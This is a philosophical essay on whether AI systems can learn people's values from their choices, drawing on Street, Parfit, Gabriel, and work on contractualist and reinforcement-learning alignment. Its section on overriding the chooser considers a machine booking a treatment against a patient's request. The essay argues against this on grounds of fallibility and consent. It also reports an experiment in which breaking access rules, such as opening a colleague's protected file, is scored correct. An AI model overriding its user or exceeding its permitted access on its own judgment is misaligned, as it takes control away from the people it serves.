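The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that a person's reasons depend on their own evaluative attitudes, and she accepts the conclusion that Smith tries to avoid. In a 2009 paper on what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, she argues that if the man's attitudes really are coherent, he has no reason to mind next Tuesday's agony. In her view, we find this absurd because of what we happen to care about, and we could have cared about something else.

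The case is hard to imagine clearly. Street's paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* distinguishes two ways to understand it. In one, which the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes, the man's preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets the booking. His earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict, and we may be objecting to the way one treats the other. In the other, he stands by the booking even while the surgeon is cutting. His attitudes would then fit together better, but it would be harder to believe that he is in agony as we know it, and our intuitions about ordinary people would be a worse guide to his reasons.

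Street's position is harder to accept in cases where other people suffer. It seems to imply that a perfectly coherent Caligula who thinks he has a reason to torture people for fun really has one. According to a commenter on the blog exapologist (2013), part of her reply is that we should put aside certain linguistic intuitions. This may make it sound less odd to say that Caligula has such a reason, but many people object on grounds other than how it sounds.

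An assistant who books the Tuesday man's appointments could learn his preferences perfectly from his diary. If her job is to book what he has most reason to choose, Street's view supports booking the operation for Tuesday, and Parfit's supports Wednesday. On Parfit's view, the diary is therefore poor evidence of when the man should have the operation.

### Choosing what looks worth choosing

Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, compares normative truths with those of logic and mathematics, which we can't discover by observing the natural world. If he is right, it is puzzling that anyone's choices should be evidence about reasons. A barometer indicates air pressure because the pressure moves it, but normative truths don't cause our choices in this way. People's answers to sums are still good evidence of the correct answers, because people work the sums out. Choices could be evidence about reasons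 in a similar way, if people choose partly by judging what is worth choosing.

Many philosophers have thought that people always do this. The guise of the good is the thesis that we want or intentionally do only what we see as good in some way. Gregory lists Aquinas, Anscombe and Davidson among its defenders and distinguishes it from the guise of reasons, the thesis that we desire to act only in ways we believe we have normative reason to act. On either thesis, a choice is like testimony from someone who believes that what she chose has something in its favor.

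A person making a choice, like a witness, can be wrong and often leaves things out. She may see something good in an option without thinking it the better of the two. She may also have her facts wrong. In Parfit's example, you jump into a canal because you falsely believe that your hotel is on fire. Like the man who takes petrol for gin, you may be acting rationally but without a reason. An observer who knows your belief is false can still learn from the jump that you think getting wet is better than burning, and can accept that judgement without accepting that you had a reason to jump.

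Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, denies that wanting something involves judging it good. He complains that the agent philosophers of action describe is a "square", and that they have forgotten people who are disaffected, silly, satanic or punk. He argues against Davidson's account of a cook who adds sage to a stew. Davidson thinks the cook's desire is naturally expressed as "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew", which, together with his belief about sage, supports adding it. But young children want things long before they have the concept of desirability. And if the sentence merely *expresses* the desire, the cook can act on the desire without having that thought, so we can't assume the thought guided him.

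Velleman also considers a subtler version of the thesis, on which to desire something is to regard it as something to be brought about. He compares this with fantasising that you are rich. You in a sense regard it as true, but you aren't judging that it is true, because you aren't trying to get the truth right, as you are when you adjust a belief to the evidence. Velleman thinks desire is like fantasy in this respect. We adjust our desires to what is attainable, which is why we can wish that we had never been born but can't strictly desire it. But nothing similar shows that we must adjust them to what is good.

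This is a serious problem for the thesis that every desire is a judgement of value, but choices could still be evidence. Velleman points out that someone can find his dinner indigestible just by getting a cramp, which indicates something about the dinner without being an opinion about it. Being attracted to a thing may likewise be evidence that it is attractive, even if the person makes no judgement. However, we trust the cramp because we know how stomachs work and have seen what usually follows. An observer who treats attraction as a sign of what is worth having needs comparable grounds for thinking that the two are correlated.

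Michael Stocker, in *Desiring the Bad* (1979), argued that the guise of the good conflicts with what we know about people. A person who is depressed, or has the listlessness that medieval writers called accidie, may see clearly that something would be good and have no desire to pursue it. In perverse moods, people may want to do something because it is bad. A defender can answer that the perverse person sees some good in it, such as the pleasure of defiance. This answer saves the thesis but weakens it. A vandal who smashes a window may well value defiance, but that is hardly evidence that there was most reason to smash it. So even if the thesis survives, a depressed person's inaction is weak evidence about what is worth doing, and an observer who relies on a perverse person's choices may mistake the bad for the good.

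### Eleven patients

Suppose that eleven people have the same kind of damaged tooth. Each can have it out today or go through several sessions of treatment to save it. Their circumstances are so alike that the same option is better supported for all of them, and each has a 60% chance of choosing it, independently of the others. The majority chooses correctly if at least six patients do. The probability of this is

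P = Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k patients out of eleven. The group therefore does a good deal better than its members, and a larger group would do better still. But if each patient has only a 40% chance of choosing correctly, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding patients makes it worse.

The benefit of asking more people also depends on their judging independently. If all eleven follow the same leaflet, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 60% of the time. More often, people share a weakness that affects only some decisions. Suppose each patient is right 80% of the time in two thirds of such decisions, but only 20% of the time in the remaining third, because a dread of long treatment misleads everyone. Each patient is still right 60% of the time on average.

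| Reliability of each chooser | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, independent | 75% | 98% |
| 40%, independent | 25% | 2% |
| 60% on average, with the shared dread | 66% | 67% |

With the shared dread, a larger group hardly helps, since no crowd can correct an error that most of its members make.

Suppose an observer with no initial opinion about which option is better sees seven patients save the tooth and four have it removed. If she takes the patients to be independent and 60% reliable, she should now be about 77% confident that saving the tooth is better supported. If she takes them to be 40% reliable, she should be only 23% confident. She can't tell from the choices which reliability is right, because "saving is better and they are 60% reliable" predicts exactly the same choices as "removal is better and they are 40% reliable". Armstrong and Mindermann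 found the same double reversal with planners and reward functions. Here, a normative fact takes the place of the reward function.

Watching the patients make many other decisions doesn't remove the problem. Two independent choosers who are each 60% reliable agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and so do two who are each 40% reliable. Agreement can show how far people are from choosing at random, but not whether they are better or worse than random.

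The observer therefore needs an estimate of the patients' competence that doesn't come from their votes. She could test them on decisions where she already knows the answer, such as whether to accept agony for no benefit. But this requires her to know something about reasons already, and to assume that people who do well on easy questions also do well on harder ones. She might instead treat being informed, calm and unhurried as signs of good judgement. We can check that calm people make fewer mistakes in arithmetic, but to check that they make better choices, she would again have to know which choices are better.

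She may only need to assume that people are usually somewhat better than chance, which resembles the kind of charity that treats people as responsive to real reasons. But this is still an assumption about how people relate to the normative facts, and she can't get it from psychology without some view about what those facts are. Given the numbers above, a modest mistake about people's competence is enough to reverse her conclusion.

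The calculation also assumes that one treatment is better. Parfit thinks that very different things are often only imprecisely equal in value, which is close to what Chang calls parity. If that is true of the two treatments, neither the seven patients nor the four made a mistake, and there is no right answer for an observer to infer from their votes.

### What is good for her

The patients were alike by stipulation, but real people differ, and an externalist can account for this. Parfit holds that no desire provides a reason, but he allows that many reasons *depend* on desires. If you want something, getting it may give you pleasure, and going without may be distressing or distracting. The pleasure or distress is then your reason, but you wouldn't have had it without the desire.

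The same is true of tastes. Sobel reports that, for Parfit, we have no reason to like or dislike a sensation. Some people like the taste of peppermint and others don't, and neither group is making a mistake. But once you like it, you have a reason to have some. Sobel thinks this comes close to the Humean view, since liking something looks like one way of wanting it. Parfit disagrees, partly because we can want future things but can like only sensations we are having now. Both can accept that a diner's reason to order the sorbet depends on facts about her.

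So an observer has to know which kind of fact she is after. If she wants to know what is good for this diner, the diner's own choices may be excellent evidence, because the diner has tasted both desserts and people are usually well informed about matters of taste. The choices of eleven strangers would help only if they shared the diner's palate. If the observer wants to know what anyone has reason to do, such as whether to keep a promise to a dying friend, the diner has no such advantage. Other people's judgements are as relevant as the diner's, and her choice to break the promise would be weak evidence that she had no reason to keep it.

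Most decisions depend on both kinds of fact. The elderly father knows better than anyone how much he enjoys salty soup, but he may be no better than his doctor at judging how much that enjoyment should count against the risk of a stroke. His choice reflects both, so his daughter can't treat it as equally reliable evidence of each.

Some reasons also vary between people because their relationships differ. Parfit notes that on many externalist theories, we have most reason to promote the well-being of ourselves and those we love. The daughter may then have a stronger reason to care about her father's health than a stranger does, even if their tastes are the same. An observer who pooled their choices without noticing the relationship would mistake a difference in their reasons for an error.

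### Could anyone know such facts?

So far the observer has needed some knowledge of reasons. Street argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that externalists can't explain how anyone has this knowledge. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. We tend to think, for example, that we have reason to survive and to look after our children, and creatures who thought so left more descendants. Street asks externalists how this influence relates to the normative facts they believe in.

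Realists could answer that evolution shaped our judgements in ways unrelated to the normative truth, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if many of them were correct. Or they could answer that our ancestors survived partly because they grasped that truth. Street thinks this is bad science, because we can explain why parents who cared for their children had more descendants without supposing that they were right to care. Her own view avoids the problem, because if reasons depend on our evaluative attitudes, whatever shaped the attitudes also shaped the reasons.

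David Enoch has developed an externalist reply in which a third fact explains why our values match the normative truth. Suppose that survival is generally good. Evolution favours creatures who value what helps them survive, so it will have led them to value many things that really are good, even though none of their ancestors detected any goodness. The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes a normative truth to show that we can know any. He can answer that we also have to rely on our senses to explain why our senses are reliable. This is a fair defence of what we already believe, but it wouldn't help someone who had no idea whether survival was good, and creatures who had evolved to value something else could defend their values in the same way.

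Externalists can also argue that careful thought could correct our evolved attitudes. For example, someone who begins by caring only about her own group may come to see that strangers' pain is just as bad. Parfit compares normative truths to mathematical ones, and we can discover mathematical truths that made no difference to our ancestors' survival. But mathematicians can prove their results to one another, whereas Street can say that moral reflection only tests some evolved judgements against others. The comparison with mathematics gives us reason to hope that reflection works, but it doesn't show that it does.

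Raz requires that rational agents be able to recognise reasons, and Chang thinks Parfit and Scanlon implicitly share this requirement. It rules out reasons hidden from every possible agent, but it doesn't guarantee that we can recognise the reasons that remain.

Street's argument applies to the calculation about the patients. If evolution has given nearly everyone the same leanings, people's judgements are not independent, even if they have never met. Suppose almost all parents put their own child's minor comfort ahead of a stranger's serious need. Evolution would have produced this agreement whether or not parents had most reason to choose this way, so the number who agree adds very little evidence that they are right. It doesn't follow that they are wrong. To find out, an observer would have to examine the arguments for partiality rather than rely on more data about what parents choose.

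### Overriding the chooser

A learner that aims to discover normative facts may conclude that the person it is learning from has made a mistake. Suppose a machine has studied thousands of dental patients, and a woman asks it to arrange to have her tooth pulled. The machine calculates that she has more reason to save the tooth. If her request is only evidence of her reasons, it seems that the machine could discount it and book the longer treatment to save the tooth.

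One argument against this is that the machine's judgement is also fallible. Say it is right 80% of the time and the woman 70% of the time, independently. When they disagree, the probability that the machine is right is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

So even a machine more reliable than she is will be wrong in over a third of their disagreements. If its designers have overestimated it and it is really right only 60% of the time, it will be right in only 39% of their disagreements, and it should have deferred to her. The designers have the same difficulty measuring its competence as the observer had with the patients.

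Fallibility doesn't fully protect the woman, since a sufficiently reliable machine would still be entitled to overrule her. But an externalist can also deny that knowing what someone has most reason to do permits anyone to make her do it. Parfit defends the Rights Principle, on which everyone has rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent. An act can therefore be wrong because someone doesn't consent, even if she could rationally have consented. The woman's refusal of the longer treatment is evidence about which treatment is better, and other evidence may outweigh it. But on Parfit's principle, her refusal can also make it wrong to treat her, however good the treatment would be.

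Humeans need an answer too, because a helper who acts on the desires a person would have after ideal deliberation may also override what she actually asks for. The problem is more serious for externalists only because the reasons they aim at needn't connect with anything she wants, or would want after ideal deliberation. But externalists can believe in irreducible facts about consent as easily as in irreducible facts about pain.

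To apply the principle, someone has to determine which "certain ways" of treating people Parfit means. Taking out a tooth without consent is clearly one of them, but it is less clear whether the daughter may stop buying ordinary soup for a father who can't get to the shop himself. If a machine has to infer the limits of people's rights from their choices, any mistake about those limits could remove the protection just when its conclusions differ from someone's. Its designers might therefore prefer to require consent from the start rather than leave the machine to work out when consent matters. This rule would sometimes protect a foolish refusal. An externalist can accept this because the rule guards against errors about reasons, or because he thinks people have a right to refuse foolishly. He can also think the daughter is entirely right about salt but would still wrong her father by secretly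 changing the labels on his tins.

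## Can values be learned without deciding where reasons come from?

Suppose the woman who smokes on 73% of evenings has an AI assistant that does her shopping. Most mornings she tells it that she wants to stop smoking. This evening she asks it to order a packet of cigarettes. Her smoking record alone can't show whether she values smoking or usually gives in to a craving. What she says in the mornings is further evidence, but the three accounts of reasons treat it differently.

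A Humean would take her remark as a report of a second desire, and would ask how strong that desire would be if she were fully informed. A voluntarist would ask whether she merely wishes to stop or has decided to give her craving no weight. An externalist would treat the remark more like testimony from someone who has noticed a reason to stop.

| Account | What the helper should infer | Evidence that counts most | What counts as her mistake | What the helper should do |
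|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humean | What she would want if she were informed and coherent | Corrected desire | Acting on a false belief, or against her stronger corrected desires | Serve her corrected desires, which may mean ordering the packet |
| Voluntarist | What she has committed herself to | Endorsement | Breaking her own commitment | Help her keep the commitment, or leave the decision to her if she hasn't made one |
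| Externalist | What she in fact has reason to do | Independent argument about pleasure, health and so on | Failing to respond to a reason, even one that connects with nothing she wants | Explain the reasons and support the better option, within the limits of her consent |
| **Where all three agree** | Something other than how often she smokes | Her choices are evidence but don't settle the matter | Smoking because she wrongly thinks it is harmless | Tell her the truth, and help her stop if her informed desires, her commitment and her health all favour it |

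None of the accounts gives most weight to choice itself, as strict revealed preference would. (The voluntarist row fits Korsgaard better than Chang, for whom it applies only if smoking and stopping are on a par.)

For many smokers the last row may be all a helper needs. A harder case, in which the three kinds of evidence conflict, tests whether a helper can stay neutral. Suppose that even with full information, this woman would want the cigarette more than to be a non-smoker. But she is a singer, has committed herself to stopping, and has more to lose from smoking than the pleasure is worth.

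### Treating values as facts about the mind

A learner can stay neutral about where reasons come from by treating values as psychological facts, as de Font-Reaulx does, and leaving open which of them anyone should act on. It could report that the woman craves nicotine in the evening, enjoys the first cigarette, regrets the third and has resolved to stop. A Humean, a voluntarist and an externalist could all accept this report and still disagree about what she should do.

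Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applies a similar idea to beliefs in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that the debate about whether objective values exist has limited significance for designers, because in practice they have to align a system with somebody's *beliefs* about value, not with value itself. This could be sensible even if the beliefs don't reflect any objective values, because shared moral beliefs help communities cooperate and resolve conflicts.

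However, designers can treat people's beliefs either as evidence or as the target to be learned. Suppose most people in a town think that smokers with lung disease don't deserve treatment. If designers treat this belief as evidence of what the town owes to smokers, a good argument against it can outweigh it, however many people hold it. If the belief itself is the target, the argument has no effect until it changes people's minds. An externalist would presumably treat the belief as evidence. Someone who thinks there is nothing for the beliefs to be right or wrong about has less reason to. The metaethical debate therefore affects the design when a whole community might be wrong. Gabriel accepts that people can be mistaken about value, so he denies that AI can become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices.

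A psychological report also leaves open which of the facts in it a helper should serve. Gabriel compares several candidates. A helper that served revealed preferences would also serve those that come from addiction or malice. Serving informed preferences would correct some errors, but designers would have to apply what he calls a "corrective lens" to what they observe, and an informed wish to harm oneself would remain uncorrected. Serving a person's interests would protect her from herself, but an act such as stealing can be in her interest even though she isn't entitled to do it. The singer's informed preferences favour ordering the packet, while the singer's interests favour holding back.

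The assistant could show the report to the woman and let her decide. This is the most neutral use of what it has learned. All three accounts can support it, since she knows her own desires well, can commit herself, and may have a right to choose. But she hired an assistant partly so that she wouldn't have to decide everything herself, and on this evening she has already told it what she wants.

### Replacing the question of source with a fair procedure

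Gabriel thinks the main task is to find a fair way to select principles, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. People hold many reasonable and conflicting beliefs about value, so even someone who had found the true theory would be imposing it on others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise recommends principles that come from a fair process of social deliberation and that people actively endorse. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling argue that the more familiar aims of following human intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that the usual justifications for these aims are of the wrong kind. They argue that principles produced by fair processes meet the standard of public justification.

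People who disagree about reasons can support the same fair procedure. A Humean may support it because she wants the benefits of cooperation, a voluntarist because the parties bind themselves by agreeing, and an externalist because fairness is a reason in its own right. They could all accept a rule that lets an assistant refuse to order cigarettes if the user has told it to, and lets the user cancel that instruction with a day's notice. They could do so without agreeing on whether the singer has most reason to smoke tonight.

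A more exact proposal shows that the procedure does need some idea of what benefits the people involved. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from contractualism, the view that people who value different things should act on the agreement they would reach under ideal conditions. Working out that agreement usually takes too much time and other resources, so they want AI systems to use approximations that require less. A system might simulate a negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted in a certain way, or follow an existing rule.

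To measure how good an arrangement x is, they suggest the Nash product, which multiplies together what each of the N people gains compared with having no agreement:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

The system should then choose the method with the highest expected product after subtracting what the method costs in computing, time and so on.

Suppose the smoker shares a flat, and she and her flatmate are considering two arrangements. Either she smokes on the balcony, or the flatmate keeps her cigarettes in a locked cupboard. The flatmate gains 2 from the first and 4 from the second. The smoker's gains depend on what counts as a benefit to her:

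| What benefits the smoker | Balcony | Locked cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the cigarettes she wants | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Keeping her commitment to stop | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 × 4 = 16 |

The same procedure recommends the balcony on one view of the smoker's good and the cupboard on the other, so someone still has to decide what counts as a gain for her. But nobody has to decide whether she feels things more strongly than her flatmate, because doubling all of her numbers would double both products in a row and leave their order the same.

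Levine and colleagues assume that the aim is mutual benefit, understood in terms of preferences or welfare, but say that much of their framework would still apply if the aim were, for example, a solution that nobody could reasonably reject. This seems right, since designers can approximate many ideals with methods that need fewer resources, but the resulting recommendations could still differ depending on the aim.

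The experiment by Levine and colleagues illustrates the dependence. They gave language models 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open an unreachable colleague's protected file without permission. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule gave the right answer. In the 120 hard ones, breaking it would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did badly on the hard cases, while models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both kinds but used the most computation. Models that first chose between the two methods came out in between. But the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, assuming that an owner would consent to damage to her property if it was to her advantage. The experiment is good evidence that models can apply a conception of advantage when instructed to, but it wasn't meant to test whether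 that conception is right.

Ideal negotiators who know everything about one another's preferences could still disagree about whether the singer's preference for a cigarette deserves any weight. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a version of the theory centred on impartial deliberation instead. Deliberators could at least discuss what counts as a benefit, but they would then be taking up the question the procedure was supposed to let them avoid.

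### Spreading confidence over the accounts

A designer who can't decide between the accounts could give each of them some probability and choose the action with the best expected score. Suppose she gives the Humean account a probability of 0.45, voluntarism 0.30 and externalism 0.25, and scores the assistant's two options as follows:

| Account | Probability | Order the packet | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
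| Humean | 0.45 | 10 | 4 |
| Voluntarist | 0.30 | 3 | 8 |
| Externalist | 0.25 | 4 | 8 |
| **Expected score** | | **6.4** | **6.2** |

The assistant should apparently order the packet. But an externalist who scored the options 8 and 16 instead of 4 and 8 would be expressing the same view, that holding back is twice as good as ordering. With those scores, ordering comes to 7.4 and holding back to 8.2, so the recommendation flips even though the probabilities and everyone's opinions about the smoker are the same.

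To prevent this, the designer would need to know how much a point on one account is worth on another, and it is hard to see how she could find out. Most Humeans care about the strength of a desire, while Parfit cares about the worth of its object. These have no obvious common unit, and she can't infer one from the smoker's choices.

The designer could rescale each account's scores so that its best option gets 1 and its worst gets 0. Holding back would then win by 0.55 to 0.45. But the result would depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose the designer adds ordering a year's supply, which a Humean scores at 6 and the other two at −12. Every account ranks this below ordering one packet, so nobody would choose it. Adding it still widens the range of scores for the voluntarist and the externalist, so the difference between holding back and ordering one packet falls to a quarter of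 the range for the voluntarist and a fifth for the externalist. For the Humean the difference is still the whole range, so ordering one packet now wins.

Multiplying the accounts' gains together, as the Nash product does for people, would make the choice of scale irrelevant. But each gain must be measured from a starting point. For two flatmates negotiating a deal, the starting point is how each would fare without one. Theories of reasons have no obvious equivalent.

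### Preferences as evidence of something else

The strategies so far mostly take the woman's preferences as given and differ over which to serve. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong thing to serve. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which holds that human values amount to preferences, that rational people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI should do the same on their behalf.

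They point out that a preference is only a ranking of two options, and that this ranking can mean a disposition to choose one, a greater liking for it, or a judgement that it is better overall. The smoker is disposed to smoke and likes it, but she judges that stopping is better, and saying that she "prefers smoking" leaves out that judgement.

A ranking also doesn't explain why someone prefers an option, so it is a poor guide to what she would want in a new situation. If the woman smokes for the nicotine, she might be glad of nicotine gum. If she smokes because her friends gather on the balcony, the gum is no use to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and propose modelling this in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each concept that matters to her, such as health or friendship. She then weighs these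 evaluations against one another, as far as she can, and finally decides what to do. An observer should treat her preferences as evidence of the reasons and values that produced them.

In their view, an AI system should serve a set of standards suited to its role. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a *good assistant*. Such an assistant is uncertain about what the user wants, leaves hard choices to her, recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and won't help her harm others. They argue that developers already do something like this. When companies train a language model on human ratings, they typically ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so the ratings measure how well the answer meets a standard, not what the raters want for themselves.

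Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that people's reasons might include a desire to avoid pain, a judgement that a film is artistic enough to be worth watching, or an act of will, such as the intention to pursue a career, for which they cite Chang. The list includes an example that fits each of the three accounts, so it looks neutral at first about the source of reasons. But all three examples are states of mind that help to explain what people do. Including them makes the psychology richer but leaves open what, if anything, gives each of them authority.

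They try to be neutral about what is good, but they take a position on what gives the standards for AI their authority. They think the people affected by a system should negotiate its standards, and that these standards get their normative force from fair and impartial agreement. They acknowledge that someone might defend similar principles by their good consequences, but they prefer agreement because people are unlikely ever to share one scale for ranking consequences. An externalist could accept the standards and still say that agreement matters only because there is an independent reason to treat people fairly.

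The position matters in practice when someone's preferences change. If the smoker learns something new, an assistant can follow her better-informed preferences. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that when preferences adapt to an addictive or oppressive environment, the later ones are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones, so the assistant can't choose between them on that basis. They answer by returning to the ideal of the good assistant, which should let values develop in acceptable ways and not manipulate them. People who disagree about where reasons come from may also disagree about which changes are acceptable.

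### What reinforcement learning might borrow from philosophy

Gabriel doubts that designers can fully separate building a learning system from adding values to it later. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it naturally fits theories such as utilitarianism, but it is less clear how to make such a system respect rights that must not be violated even to increase the total.

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue that researchers who use reinforcement learning should pay more attention to the philosophy of normativity. They complain that the field often has no clear criteria for calling a system's behaviour moral, and that when a system is trained on human feedback, the only available justification for its decisions is that they maximised the reward. They want designers to distinguish what is right overall from the considerations that contribute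 to making it right. For example, if you break a promise to meet a friend in order to save a drowning child, you do what is right overall. But your promise was still a reason to meet her, which is why you owe her an apology.

Knoks and Slavkovik consider someone choosing between a cigarette and a run. Smoking is pleasant but harms her health, while the run is uncomfortable but healthy. A system that stores only one reward number for each option can rank the two, but it can't represent the separate reasons for and against each.

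Knoks and Slavkovik apply the distinction to existing systems. Noothigattu and colleagues taught a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, partly by inferring rewards from demonstrations of the desired play. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the inferred rewards mix the aims of the game with the intended moral penalties, so they provide no separate moral standard for judging the program. A reward function inferred from the smoker's evenings would likewise mix her enjoyment with whatever effect her resolution has had.

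Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use several reward functions, one for each value, and rank the values in a fixed order. Knoks and Slavkovik think this is much better, because it allows for different kinds of reason. But they object to the fixed order, because a child's welfare outweighs a promise when the child is drowning, but the promise might matter more in other situations.

Their approach also shows how far a designer can get without a theory of where reasons come from. They divide explanation into stages. Asked why you ought to donate to Doctors Without Borders, a utilitarian and a Kantian can both answer that people are dying. Explaining why *that* is a reason takes a further theory, and here the two would differ. Chang's question about source comes after that, since even two utilitarians might answer it differently. So an assistant could explain that it held back the order because the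 woman had asked for help with stopping, and everyone could accept that explanation, even though it leaves the later questions open.

The designer still has to decide which considerations the assistant should count and how much weight to give them. The craving, for example, might count for a Humean but not for Korsgaard or Parfit. The division of labour helps with explanation once designers have a list of reasons, but the three accounts differ on what belongs on the list in this case.

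### Who decides what was a mistake?

This disagreement affects the learning as well as the later decision about what to do. To infer the woman's values from her behaviour, an observer has to treat some of it as error, and choosing which parts can favour one of the accounts before the inference begins.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for example, suggest that observers assume people are *resource-rational*, meaning they make good use of limited time and thinking power. Many apparent biases then make sense as shortcuts, such as habits, which save the effort of planning. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simplicity fails, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope this assumption can succeed because it restricts the kinds of mistake people can make. Observers who assume resource-rationality also give more weight to choices people make after longer deliberation.

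Now suppose the singer sits at her kitchen table for an hour, thinks carefully about her voice and her resolution, and then lights a cigarette. An observer who assumes resource rationality would take this as stronger evidence that she values smoking than a cigarette she lit without thinking. A voluntarist could take it as an especially clear failure of will, since she had her commitment in mind and broke it anyway. An externalist would ask whether she had understood what she stood to lose. The assumption fits the Humean account best, since it identifies what she values with what she would choose after more thought. (Even a Humean might doubt that an hour spent craving a cigarette is good deliberation.)

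An observer could try to avoid the problem by recording the craving, the enjoyment and the resolution separately, without combining them or calling anything a mistake. This is an improvement, and it may need only psychological assumptions. But the observer can't say what the woman values *on the whole* without deciding how to combine the parts, and the assistant can't act on the record without deciding this too.

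The best reply is that the accounts may agree often enough for most practical purposes. Philosophers disagree deeply about which ends are rational, but Gabriel notes that most people accept some core elements of a good life, such as health, security, education and relationships. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly expect people to agree much more easily on norms for AI than on how to rank all possible consequences. A helper who corrects false beliefs, avoids manipulation and respects refusals would do well on any of the three accounts.

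A helper can also look for options that are close to the best on every account. Suppose the assistant could wait an hour, remind the woman of what she said that morning, and order the packet if she still wants it. If a Humean scores this at 9 and the other two score it at 7, its expected score is 7.9, well above the 6.4 for ordering at once. It would still have the higher expected score if we multiplied all the externalist's scores by seven. The choice of scale still matters in principle, but only a large error by the designer would change what the assistant should do.

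This works because waiting does little harm and the woman might change her mind, but it doesn't work for people whose preferences have adapted to deprivation. Gabriel quotes Sen's observation that someone who has had a life of misfortune, with few opportunities and little hope, may be more easily reconciled to it than someone who grew up with more. Another woman, who has had such a life, might ask an assistant to find her another badly paid job close to home. She knows that better jobs exist, has pictured herself in them, and sincerely endorses her modest life, so she will give the same answer if the assistant waits an hour and asks again. A Humean and a voluntarist may find nothing to correct. An externalist may think she has strong reasons to want more, and that her contentment results from how others have treated her.
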